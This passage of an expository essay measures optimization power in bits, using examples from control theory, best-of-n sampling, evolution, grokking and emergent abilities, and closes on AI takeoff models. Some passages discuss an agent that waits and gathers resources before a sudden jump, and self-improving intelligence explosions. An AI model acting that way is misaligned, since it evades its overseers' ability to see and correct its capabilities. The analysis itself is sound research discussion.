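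Their chaotic example gives a limit on the rate of observation. The logistic map replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with *rx*(1 − *x*) at every step. For some values of *r*, nearby numbers move apart, on average by a factor of 2^λ per step. If a controller can only adjust *r* slightly and can't observe *x*, uncertainty about *x* grows by at least λ bits per step, where λ is the smallest value its adjustments allow. To stop this growth, the controller has to observe at least λ bits per step. For example, if small gaps double at each step, keeping *x* inside an interval requires measuring it to within half that interval every time. A controller that only just meets this requirement makes no net reduction in uncertainty, even though it has to keep observing and adjusting.

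*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that the theorem covers a single action and that physicists have found similar results for the thermodynamic entropy of a system under repeated control.

### Wentworth's question

Wentworth asked whether a similar limit holds for optimization, so that observing *k* more bits allows at most *k* more bits of optimization. To make the question precise, he gives a system a random goal and lets it choose an action based on the goal and its observations. He measures optimization as the number of bits of information the outcome alone gives about the goal. A system that can bring about any one of 2ⁿ outcomes on demand gets *n* bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score for hitting one target among 2ⁿ equally likely outcomes.

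The limit holds in the example of flipping a bit, but Wentworth found that it fails in general. Suppose a machine displays any million-bit message a user enters along with the right 50-bit password, but displays only zeros if the password is wrong. A user who guesses the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of being right, so on average they control only about a billionth of a bit of the display. If they see the password first, those 50 observed bits let them control all million bits.

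In a variant that needs only one observed bit, a person chooses a million-digit binary number, and a display shows it if its last digit matches a hidden coin, or shows 0 otherwise. Someone who can see the coin can choose the other 999,999 digits freely, while someone who can't see it fails half the time and so controls about half a million bits on average. Observing the one bit therefore adds about half a million bits of control.

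Still, observing one bit can at most double a system's total and add two bits. Without the observation, the system can guess the hidden bit's more useful value, weighted by how likely each value is, and act on the guess. This preserves at least half the bits it would have with the observation, minus at most one because someone looking at the outcome may not know whether the guess was right. Each further observed bit can double the total again, so 50 observed bits can turn a billionth of a bit into a million bits.

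This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd, because entropy measures how narrow the range of final states is, not whether the controller chose that range. In the password example, a user who doesn't know the password nearly always gets a display of zeros, which has almost no entropy. A user who learns the password can replace the zeros with a chosen message, and the final entropy is about as low as before.

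The case is harder if a wrong password leaves the display's million random digits unchanged. A user who learns the password by observing only 50 bits can then remove a million bits of entropy that a blind user could not. The theorem still holds, because *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines the open-loop term as the most entropy a blind controller could remove from *any* starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A blind user who always entered that password would clear the display every time, so the open-loop term includes the million bits. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of 1,000,050 bits, and the user removes no more than a million.

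Such large gains also require something like the lock to exist already, and building it takes optimization too. If the baseline is somebody typing random passwords, and the ordering ranks only whether the lock opens, then opening it scores 50 bits, the same number the user observed. The million bits appear when the baseline leaves out the machine that turns a password into control of a display. The number of bits a real system observes per second therefore doesn't give a useful upper bound on its optimization power unless we also know what lock-like mechanisms are in its environment.

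### Random search slows down

Random search is the easiest optimizer to measure, because its power follows from its definition. Suppose the program described earlier, which draws from a continuum and keeps the best state so far, makes one draw a second. The best of *N* draws scores on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) / ln 2 bits.

The sum in brackets is the harmonic number *H*_N. It arises because the *N*th draw has a one in *N* chance of being the best so far. If it is, it beats the old record by 1.44 bits on average, the same as the average score of a single blind draw. So the *N*th draw adds 1.44/*N* bits on average.

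After a thousand draws, the program has 10.8 bits on average, and its power has fallen from 1.44 bits in the first second to 0.0014 bits a second. To reach the 40 bits calculated earlier for the rocket's return, it would need about 600 billion draws, which would take about twenty thousand years. If its total number of draws instead doubled every year, it would gain about one bit a year indefinitely.

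The value of what a search finds, like its rarity, can grow more slowly as the search continues. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers plans made by combining components. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components, so if the gain from a good plan is proportional to how many components it has, searching longer gives logarithmic returns. This result depends on gains being roughly uniform across scales, and a long search would have better returns in a domain where larger plans are disproportionately better.

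A searcher can also avoid the slowdown by getting information from partial success. A lock with twenty two-position dials has about a million settings, so opening it by setting all the dials at random will take about a million attempts. If each dial clicks when it is in the right position, twenty attempts are enough. Opening the lock counts as 20 bits either way, but the average power rises from about 0.00002 bits per attempt to at least 1.

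### Picking the best of several answers

Developers of language models use random search under the name best-of-*n* sampling. The model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a separate program scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the answers away from the model's usual behaviour, researchers use the KL divergence between the distribution of selected answers and the model's original distribution, with the selected answers first. The usual formula is

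log(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

in natural units. For *n* = 1,000, it gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits.

The same search scores 10.8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The two figures differ because even a single blind draw scores 1.44 bits on his measure through luck, but has a divergence of zero because it leaves the distribution unchanged. The difference approaches about 2.3 bits for large *n*. Both figures rise by about one bit whenever *n* doubles, so both kinds of power fall in proportion to 1/*n*.

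Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of samples increases. Yudkowsky's measure also gives the better answer 1 bit, because choosing at random would find it half the time.

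The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that the samples are unlikely to repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ nats. With a thousand samples and no answer likelier than one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 nats. They also show that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the original model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, so the best of three samples wins at most 75% of the time.

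Researchers who use this divergence usually want it to be small, because that suggests the model has kept its other abilities. They look for methods that gain a lot of reward for little divergence, and Beirami and colleagues found that very good trade-offs are possible with fewer than a thousand samples. A high number of bits is therefore a warning here, although it is an achievement on Yudkowsky's measure. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of *n* − 1 − log(*n*) nats for the reverse order, which is about 1,431 bits for a thousand samples.

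### Rolling down a bowl

A ball that always moves straight downhill, at a speed proportional to the slope, follows what mathematicians call gradient flow. Imagine a perfectly round bowl in *d* dimensions, in which the ball's distance from the bottom shrinks exponentially at a rate *k*. Suppose the baseline makes all positions within a distance *R* of the bottom equally likely, and lower positions rank higher. When the ball is at distance *x*, the share of positions at least as good is (*x*/*R*)^d, so it has *d* log₂(*R*/*x*) bits. The distance shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time, and therefore

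power = *dk* / ln 2,

which never changes.

In three dimensions, with the distance shrinking at 10% a second, the power is 0.43 bits a second. A plot of the ball's height would show most of the progress in the first half minute and almost none afterwards. On the optimization curve, the last imperceptible movements add as many bits per second as the initial descent, because the share of better positions keeps halving at the same rate.

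Flint's program for the square root of two behaves this way once it is close to the answer. With his step size, the error shrinks by about 1.6% per step, a gain of 0.023 bits per step, or one bit every 43 steps. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so the program's curve eventually stops rising. In an ideal continuum, the bits would increase without limit as the ball approached the bottom.

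If the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, the power starts higher and falls as the ball nears the bottom along the steep directions. It then settles at *d* times the slowest direction's rate, divided by ln 2. A landscape with ridges and several valleys has no such simple formula.

The ball's power depends on the dimension because the slope moves the ball in every dimension at once. Random search doesn't use the slope. Its power per draw is the same in any number of dimensions and keeps falling as the search continues.

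### Bits per generation

Biologists measured the rate of natural selection in bits long before LessWrong writers discussed optimization power. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* names Motoo Kimura as one of the first to describe natural selection as a process of gaining information about the environment.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. This measures the improbability achieved and is very close to Yudkowsky's measure. Kimura found that genetic information accumulates at a rate proportional to the loss of fitness involved in replacing one version of a gene with a better one. He estimated that about 10⁸ bits had accumulated in the 500 million years since the start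 of the Cambrian, an average power of 0.2 bits a year.

In 1995, Robert Worden derived a limit on how fast selection can increase the genetic information expressed in a species' traits, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. Yudkowsky popularized a version of the argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two of a couple's sixteen children survive, that is one in eight, or 3 bits of selection. Worden's limit applies to the whole species, not to each couple. At one bit per generation and 25 years per generation, five million years of human evolution would add at most 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes.

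Yudkowsky went further and argued that mammals could maintain at most about 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA against copying errors. A computer simulation contradicted him. He had assumed, correctly, that each harmful mutation eventually leads to one death, but had overlooked that one death can remove many mutations at once. Yudkowsky's *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that if individuals carry *N* harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √*N* mutations. Eliminating the worse half then removes about √*N* mutations per individual. By similar reasoning, beneficial mutations can spread at a rate that grows with the square root of the genome's size.

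David MacKay had published the same kind of result in 1999. In his model, a population without sexual recombination gains up to about 1 bit per generation, while one with recombination can gain on the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits. A genome of 10⁸ bits could therefore gain about 10,000 bits per generation. Worden replied that MacKay had assumed that every gene adds independently to fitness. Worden considers this assumption so unrealistic that the result applies to no actual organism, and he stands by his own limit.

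Another reason for caution about the square root is that the argument behind it counts favoured sites rather than bits. Suppose a genome has a million two-way sites, each starting in the favoured state half the time. The better half of the population reproduces, and mating reshuffles the genes completely. The average number of favoured sites then rises by roughly 400 per generation. After ten generations, a typical genome has gained 4,000 favoured sites, but a random genome would do as well about once in 10¹⁵ tries, which is only 50 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The number of bits grows roughly with the square of the number of generations for a while, so the power increases even though the number of sites gained per generation hardly changes. Fixing all million sites would be worth a million bits and take on the order of a thousand generations, so the *average* power over the whole process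 is still on the order of √*G*.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define information without counting sites. They take the distribution of populations, genomes or traits that evolution would produce under selection, and measure its KL divergence from the distribution without selection. In the example of a million sites, this gives about 46 bits for the genomes after ten generations, close to the 50 on Yudkowsky's measure. If selection always fixes *n* particular DNA letters and leaves the rest random, both measures give 2*n* bits.

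They prove that the information in a population can increase in one generation by at most

*k* × population size × cost of selection,

where *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The cost is the KL divergence between how parents are distributed with selection and without it. If only the fitter half of a population reproduces, the cost is 1 bit, so a sexual population of 10,000 could in principle gain up to 20,000 bits in a generation. Kimura's and Worden's limits amounted to the cost alone, without the population size.

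Selection approaches the higher limit only when it acts weakly on each gene. Suppose a new gene variant appears in one individual out of a hundred. Without selection, it has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone, so guaranteeing that it spreads is worth log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. Letting only that individual reproduce guarantees this, but the cost is also 6.6 bits, so selection gains one bit per bit of cost. Selection that only slightly improves the variant's chances gains much less in total but up to a hundred bits per bit of cost, because the cost doesn't go toward making the variant spread quickly.

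Hledík and colleagues calculate that, under favourable assumptions, information equal to a tenth of the human genome's capacity could accumulate in about a million generations, an average of 600 bits per generation. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some reversed earlier gains.

They also simulated 40 individuals with a thousand sites each. Weak selection shifted each site only slightly, but together the shifts amounted to 88 bits in the trait under selection. Once the population reached that level, selection continued but only offset the effects of mutation, so the average power was zero by Altair's definition. Optimization power therefore leaves out the work a system does to stay where it is.

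All these figures are per generation, so comparing the optimization power of different species requires converting them to bits per unit time. One bit per generation is about 26,000 bits a year for a bacterium that divides every twenty minutes, and 0.04 bits a year for humans.

### Bits per episode

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly attempts a task, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the only feedback on each attempt, or episode, is pass or fail, an episode can convey at most 1 bit, and only when both results are equally likely. With a pass rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits, because most episodes end in a failure that was nearly certain. If a software agent works for five hours and receives a single pass or fail, the system learns at most 0.2 bits an hour. If a teacher instead showed the system a correct answer that it would have produced once in a million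 tries, that example would convey about 20 bits.

These figures count information gained. We can instead count improbability achieved, with the untrained system's behaviour as the baseline. If the system passes once in a million attempts before training and always passes afterwards, its success counts as 19.9 bits. The untrained system would need a million attempts on average to pass for the first time. Each pass-or-fail result conveys about 0.00002 bits, so the information gained in this example totals about 21 bits, close to the improbability achieved.

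When a system learns something general, it can improve by many more bits than it received as feedback. Suppose one success on a task with a pass rate of one in a thousand reveals a trick that also solves a hundred other, independent tasks of the same difficulty. The success conveys about 10 bits, but passing the other hundred tasks counts as about 1,000 bits of improvement. If the baseline were random text instead of the system's answers before the first episode, the score would be far higher, and nearly all of it would come from earlier training.

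Running copies in parallel increases optimization power without changing the bits per episode. If each attempt takes a minute, one copy takes almost two years to make a million attempts, while ten thousand copies take an hour and forty minutes.

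## Exponential, dipping and sudden curves

Average power doesn't show whether a system gained its bits steadily or all at the end. In his toolbox *Draft*, Altair suggests plotting optimization over the whole trajectory, and he sketches three curves that all rise a long way in the same interval. The first rises exponentially, a pattern he considers extremely common. The second falls for a while and then climbs past the exponential one. The third stays nearly flat until it suddenly shoots up, which he compares to a fast takeoff.

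He reads the dip as a possible sign of investment. An agent may accept worse states now because it expects them to lead to better ones, so a dip could indicate an agent in the system. The jump could come from an agent that waits, learning and gathering resources, until it decides to use them to reach better states as fast as possible. He offers no mechanism for the exponential curve, but suspects there are theorems about which systems produce it.

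Altair calls the exponential a pattern of optimization "power", although the curves seem to plot optimization itself. The shape is the same either way for an exact exponential, because if a system's bits double every month, the number of bits it gains each month also doubles.

### Growth that feeds on itself

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size. A more general rule is

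d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*p*,

where *k* is a positive constant. The exponent *p* determines how strongly growth feeds on itself, since doubling *x* multiplies its rate of growth by 2^*p*. To solve the equation, rewrite it as *x*^(−*p*) d*x* = *k* d*t* and integrate both sides, starting from an amount *x*₀ at time zero.

If *p* is below 1, the solution is

*x* = (*x*₀^(1−*p*) + (1 − *p*)*kt*)^(1/(1−*p*)).

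This is a straight line when *p* = 0 and the parabola (√*x*₀ + *kt*/2)² when *p* = 1/2. If *p* is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential *x*₀e^(*kt*). If *p* is above 1, the first formula still holds, but its bracket now shrinks as time passes. It reaches zero at

*t** = 1/((*p* − 1)*kx*₀^(*p*−1)),

and at that moment *x* becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. For *p* = 2 the solution is *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*), which becomes infinite at 1/(*kx*₀).

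Parabolic, exponential and hyperbolic curves look much alike at first. In *Recycling and growth in early evolution and today*, Schuster plots several curves that all start at a height of 1 with a slope of 1. At time 0.5, the parabola has reached 1.56, the exponential 1.65 and the hyperbola 2. At time 0.9, they have reached 2.1, 2.5 and 10, and at time 1 the hyperbola is infinite.

Doubling times distinguish these curves sooner. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. Doubling times grow by 41% with each doubling when *p* = 1/2, stay constant when *p* = 1, and halve when *p* = 2. The ratio of successive doubling times also gives *p*. If successive doublings take 10, 7 and 4.9 months, the ratio is 0.7 and *p* is about 1.5. If the pattern continued, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the next eleven and a half months.

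Shrinking doubling times don't guarantee that a curve will become infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of d*x*/d*t* = *x* log *x*, which grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. With natural logarithms and a start at 2, its first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. The ratio between successive doubling times rises toward 1, and their sum grows without limit. Likewise, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive but fits a curve that always stays finite. So one has to check whether the doubling times keep shrinking by a similar fraction, and a short record can't show whether that will continue.

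Real feedback also takes time to go round its loop. If a microphone stands 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can finish by any given date, so the total can't reach infinity by then, however much each round adds. In practice something else, such as a lack of materials, usually limits the growth earlier. A hyperbola may still describe a long stretch of growth well before that happens.

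### Molecules that copy themselves

Some molecules may have copied themselves before there were cells. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith modelled them with the same growth equation, as Karev and Koonin explain in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (2013). In this model, exponential growth leads to "survival of the fittest", slower growth to "survival of everybody", and faster growth to "survival of the common".

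In the exponential case, each molecule makes copies independently of the others. Twice as many molecules therefore make twice as many copies.

Parabolic growth comes from copies that stick to their templates. In many laboratory systems, a short strand resembling DNA serves as a template for a new strand. The two stay paired for a while, and neither can copy itself until they separate. *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) shows how this leads to *p* = 1/2. Pairs form when two free strands meet, so the number of pairs is proportional to the square of the number of free strands. When nearly all strands are in pairs, a hundredfold increase in the total gives only ten times as many free strands, and therefore ten times as much copying.

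Hyperbolic growth occurs when two molecules have to cooperate to make a third. The number of encounters rises with the square of the concentration, so *p* = 2. *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators* (Piñero and Solé, 2018) gives the time at which the solution becomes infinite as 1/(*hx*₀), where *h* is the rate constant and *x*₀ is the initial concentration, so doubling the initial concentration halves that time.

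The slogans follow from the solutions. Suppose one type of molecule has twice the rate constant of another. With *p* = 1/2, their numbers settle at a ratio of four to one, so the slower type keeps a fifth of the population indefinitely. With *p* = 1 and equal starting numbers, the slower type makes up about 3% of the population after the faster one has doubled ten times, and 0.1% after twenty. With *p* = 2, the faster type can lose if it starts out rarer. For example, if it starts a thousand times rarer, it has grown by only 0.2% when the predicted number of the slower type becomes infinite.

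The exponent can change along the curve. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, model the pairing of strands directly instead of assuming a value of *p*. Rare strands seldom meet, so a new type grows exponentially at first and slows as it becomes common. The simple equation absurdly implies that growth per molecule becomes infinitely fast as numbers approach zero, so no type could die out. In the fuller model, some types do die out, which limits "survival of everybody". Someone who measured *p* while a type was rare would get 1 and overestimate its later growth.

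### What makes a curve sudden

Even an ordinary exponential can surprise people. Schuster uses the old story of water lilies that double their cover every year. They covered an eighth of the pond three years ago and half of it last year, and today they cover it all. Their growth rate stayed the same throughout, so a plot of the logarithm of the area would be a straight line.

Under hyperbolic feedback, growth curves upward even on a logarithmic plot. The pattern is visible in the data well before the curve becomes nearly vertical, because each doubling takes less time than the last, by a similar fraction. The curve steepens without any critical moment, and nothing outside the feedback loop has to change.

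A threshold can produce a jump with no such run-up. One example is a ball resting in the left of two neighbouring valleys while the ground slowly tilts to the right. One equation for this is d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x* − *x*³, where *x* is the ball's position and *r* is the tilt. As *r* rises from 0 to 0.385, the ball creeps from −1 to −0.58. Just beyond that tilt, the left valley disappears and the ball rolls to about 1.15. Mathematicians call such a change in the number or type of a system's resting places a bifurcation. Levelling the ground doesn't bring the ball back, because the right valley is still there. The ball returns only when the tilt passes −0.385. If a system fails to return when the cause is reversed, that is good evidence of this kind of threshold. Before the jump, the ball recovers more and more slowly from small pushes, which may serve as an early warning.

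Other jumps use up a stock that accumulated while the curve was flat, and they end when the stock runs out. Suppose a mission on Dynasys takes ten years to make fuel for the flight home. If states count as good only when the samples are on Earth, the optimization curve stays flat for all ten years, although a fuel gauge would have shown the progress. Altair's agent that bides its time fits this pattern, as does snow that gathers on a slope all winter and comes down in an afternoon. The avalanche also involves a threshold, which determines when the snow starts to move, while the amount of snow limits how far the jump can go.

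Finally, the system may have improved steadily even though its score jumped. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each of which must go right, and errors are independent. A system with 90% reliability per step completes the task 0.5% of the time, and one with 99% reliability completes it 61% of the time. If the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every six months, the success rate at six-month intervals is 0.5%, 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. An observer who sees only finished tasks may think that the system learned the job in about a year. If the jump disappears when the steps are scored separately, it came from the scoring method.

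### Grokking and the progress beneath it

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported a sudden curve in small neural networks that became a test case for studying such curves. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on new ones. Much later in training, they abruptly began to get the new ones right too, which researchers call grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked inside such a network. They built a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, and trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Accuracy on those sums quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on the rest stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the training data and then rose to nearly 100%.

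By then the network had a general method. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and added by rotating, using five different frequencies at once. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could go back through the training run and measure how much of it was already present. They measured the network's error when it could use only the five key frequencies, and its error when it could use everything except those frequencies. Both changed steadily before the jump. Training had three phases: the network memorized the examples, built the general method, and then lost the memorized answers. It lost them because of weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's internal numbers. Accuracy jumped during this third phase, after the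 network had built the general method.

A coarse score doesn't fully explain the plateau in grokking. The network's test loss, a continuous measure of error, also stayed high during the plateau, so replacing accuracy with loss doesn't make the curve gradual. The memorized answers hid the improvement by interfering with the general method. In this respect, grokking is more like the fuel on Dynasys than the 50-step task.

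Later work has explained parts of the mechanism. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces which frequencies the network learns to a "lottery ticket" process, in which random differences at the start favour some features over others. The length of the delay has proved harder to explain. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that grokking often accompanies changes in the overall size of a network's weights, but that nobody has established whether one causes the other. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a theory of the delay, which it says earlier studies left unexplained.

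Researchers also disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, like water freezing. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) reviews several accounts that treat it as one and finds that they don't agree on a single explanation. A rival account compares grokking to the slow settling of glass. The review's caution seems right, since several mechanisms could produce a long delay followed by a sharp change.

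The hidden measures are also limited in practice because researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Nanda and colleagues could track the five frequencies only because they knew which five the trained network used.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

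Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. Many of the tasks used all-or-nothing scores, such as whether the answer matched exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their case that the jumps became smooth, predictable curves when the same models received a continuous score, such as the probability they gave to each piece of the correct answer. The 50-step task shows how this can happen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same warning about any score with a pass mark.

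Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of 34 transformers by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much a model's predictions improve when it can use earlier parts of the same text. In every model with more than one layer, this improvement rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training. At the same time, the models formed "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of a word and predict that the same text will follow it again. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities.

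These results show that some jumps are real, but they don't refute Schaeffer's explanation of the others. His argument is about models of different sizes, whereas Olsson's jump occurs during the training of a single model. Overall prediction error can fall smoothly even if many separate skills appear suddenly at different times, because it is an average over a wide variety of text.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody could calculate such qualitative jumps in advance from the small changes that precede them. Grokking, one of its examples, is weak support for this claim, because the changes during the plateau looked insignificant only until Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure. But they developed their measures too late to forecast that first run, so the claim that such jumps are unpredictable in principle is neither proved nor refuted.

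The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a yes-or-no score but rises continuously on a finer one. The two scores are different state orderings, so each gives its own curve, as with the rocket's flight. A user who needs a correct answer to the whole problem has good reason to care about the sudden curve, but the gradual one is better for predicting the jump.

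### Dips without agents

Altair says only that a dip *could* indicate an agent. How strongly a dip suggests an agent depends on how often systems without agents produce one, and they do so quite easily.

A ball with some momentum can trace the same shape of curve as an investment that paid off, without any investment. Suppose that lower is better, and that the baseline makes every height from 0 to 10 metres equally likely. The ball starts at 10 metres, rolls through a valley 2 metres high, crosses a 5-metre hump and settles in a second valley at half a metre. Its score rises from 0 bits to 2.3, falls to 1, and then rises to 4.3.

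Chemical reactions often have to cross a barrier too. Hydrogen and oxygen release energy when they form water, but their molecules must first stretch or break existing bonds, which takes energy. If lower energy ranks higher, the molecules move down the ordering before they move up. The random motion of the molecules can supply the energy they need, but at room temperature it so rarely supplies enough that the mixture can sit unchanged for years, until a spark sets it off.

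Simulated annealing, a common search method in computing, produces dips by design. The program makes small random changes to a candidate solution and keeps every improvement. It also accepts some changes for the worse, with a probability of e^(−*drop in score*/*temperature*), and gradually lowers the "temperature". At a temperature of 1, it accepts a change that lowers the score by 2 about 14% of the time. At 0.2, it accepts the same change about once in 22,000 tries. The designer included these dips to help the program escape from poor solutions, but the program does not predict what will follow any particular dip.

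Dips are also unavoidable in some systems. In the earlier eight-state example, where each state leads to the next better one and the best leads back to the worst, every trajectory repeatedly loses 3 bits and then regains them.

An agent may produce no dip, either because it can improve without sacrificing anything first or because the ordering doesn't register its sacrifices. For example, a baker who spends her savings on an oven falls in a ranking by cash but hardly moves in a ranking by total assets. Bits also can't go below zero, so a system that starts with 1 bit can lose only 1, however much it gives up.

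An experiment would be more informative than the curve. One could remove the reward on the far side of the dip and let the system learn this before it starts. A dip that disappears when the reward is removed is much better evidence of an agent than a dip alone. A baker who learns that her street is about to close will keep her savings. The ball will cross the hump even if someone has filled in the second valley, and simulated annealing will accept the same bad step with the same probability, because that probability depends only on the temperature and how much worse the step makes the solution.

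### The same growth on different baselines

All these shapes also depend on the baseline distribution. Suppose a quantity doubles at every step, from 1 to 1,024 in ten steps, and larger values rank higher.

If chance values follow a power-law tail with exponent 1, the probability of a value of at least *x* is 1/*x*. Each doubling of *x* halves this probability, so the system gains exactly one bit per step and finishes with 10, and its optimization curve is a straight line. If chance values instead follow an exponential tail with mean 1, the probability is e^(−*x*), and the score is *x*/ln 2 bits. The system then starts with 1.44 bits, doubles its score at every step and finishes with about 1,477 bits, half of which it gains in the last step.

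Other baselines bend the curve further. If the baseline is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the final score is about 756,000 bits. If it is a very heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of at least *x* is 1/(1 + log₂ *x*), the final score is 3.5 bits, and each step adds less than the one before. For any quantity that keeps rising, one can construct a baseline that gives almost any rising curve, so an observer who chooses the baseline after seeing the data can also choose the curve's shape.

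Two of Altair's statements appear to conflict but are compatible if each uses a different baseline, although he didn't put it that way. In 2012 he wanted constant power to mean exponentially rising expected utility. In 2023 he described an exponential as power that keeps increasing. Here *x* is the utility reached on a single known trajectory. With the 1/*x* baseline, the slope of the optimization curve is proportional to (d*x*/d*t*)/*x*, which is his 2012 formula for positive utilities, so exponential growth in *x* means constant power. With the exponential tail, the slope is proportional to d*x*/d*t*, so the same growth means exponentially increasing power.

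The 1/*x* tail makes sense only if *x* has a natural zero, so it brings back the old problem with the zero of utility. The exponential tail avoids this problem because adding a constant to every value, including the baseline's, changes nothing.

Neither baseline is right for every system, but copying gives some support to Altair's claim that exponential curves are common. Suppose a molecule has a one-in-a-million chance of forming in any one droplet, independently of the others, and we rank states by how many consecutive droplets in a numbered row contain it, starting from the first. Each additional droplet then adds 19.9 bits. If the filled stretch doubles every hour, so does the number of bits, and a stretch that began with one droplet scores about 20,400 bits after ten hours. Replicators that grow parabolically would produce a parabolic optimization curve on the same baseline.

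Chess ratings involve a similar choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the standard Elo scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. It is unclear which description is better.

Many changes of scale preserve a rise to infinity at a finite date. If *x* rises this way, so does its score in bits, as long as the baseline gives every finite level some probability of being exceeded. With the 1/*x* baseline, the hyperbola 1/(1 − *t*) has gained only about 10 bits by time 0.999, but its score becomes infinite at time 1.

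The converse is false, because the number of bits can become infinite when nothing else does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a machine whose average time between failures becomes infinite on the day its reliability reaches 100%. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning that the infinity comes from how we measure. The rocket's flight home also has one if we rank it by distance from Earth and treat the samples as a point. Its score then becomes infinite at touchdown, even though the rocket flew at a steady speed all the way.

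## Self-improving AI: models of takeoff and the measured record

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument doesn't specify how much each improvement helps with the next. In the growth rule d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*p*, a self-improving machine might have a *p* below 1, so that each doubling takes longer than the last, or above 1, so that *x* reaches infinity at a finite date. Most of the debate about takeoff concerns the size of *p* and how anyone could measure it.

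### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the problem as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

"Optimization power" means effort here, as Bostrom uses it, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes.

The shape of the curve depends on the assumptions about the two quantities. If a human team of constant size does all the work and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. If the system does all the work, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance also halves whenever intelligence doubles, the rate is proportional to the square of intelligence and growth is hyperbolic. But if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, growth is linear again, even though the system is improving itself.

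Bostrom calls the point at which the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than people do the "crossover". It may not be obvious from the rate of improvement. Suppose human effort is 10 units, the system's effort equals its intelligence, which starts at 1, and recalcitrance is constant. At the crossover, intelligence has risen tenfold, but total effort has only risen from 11 units to 20, so the rate of improvement hasn't quite doubled.

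In *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), Benthall complained that Bostrom defines optimization power only in terms of the rate of change and recalcitrance, an equally vague term, and called this an "empty definition". The complaint is fair if recalcitrance can only be found by dividing effort by the observed rate, because the equation then holds whatever happens. It no longer applies if effort and recalcitrance are measured separately, for example by counting researchers and recording how many researcher-years each doubling of efficiency took. Economists have since tried to do that.

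### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's doubts

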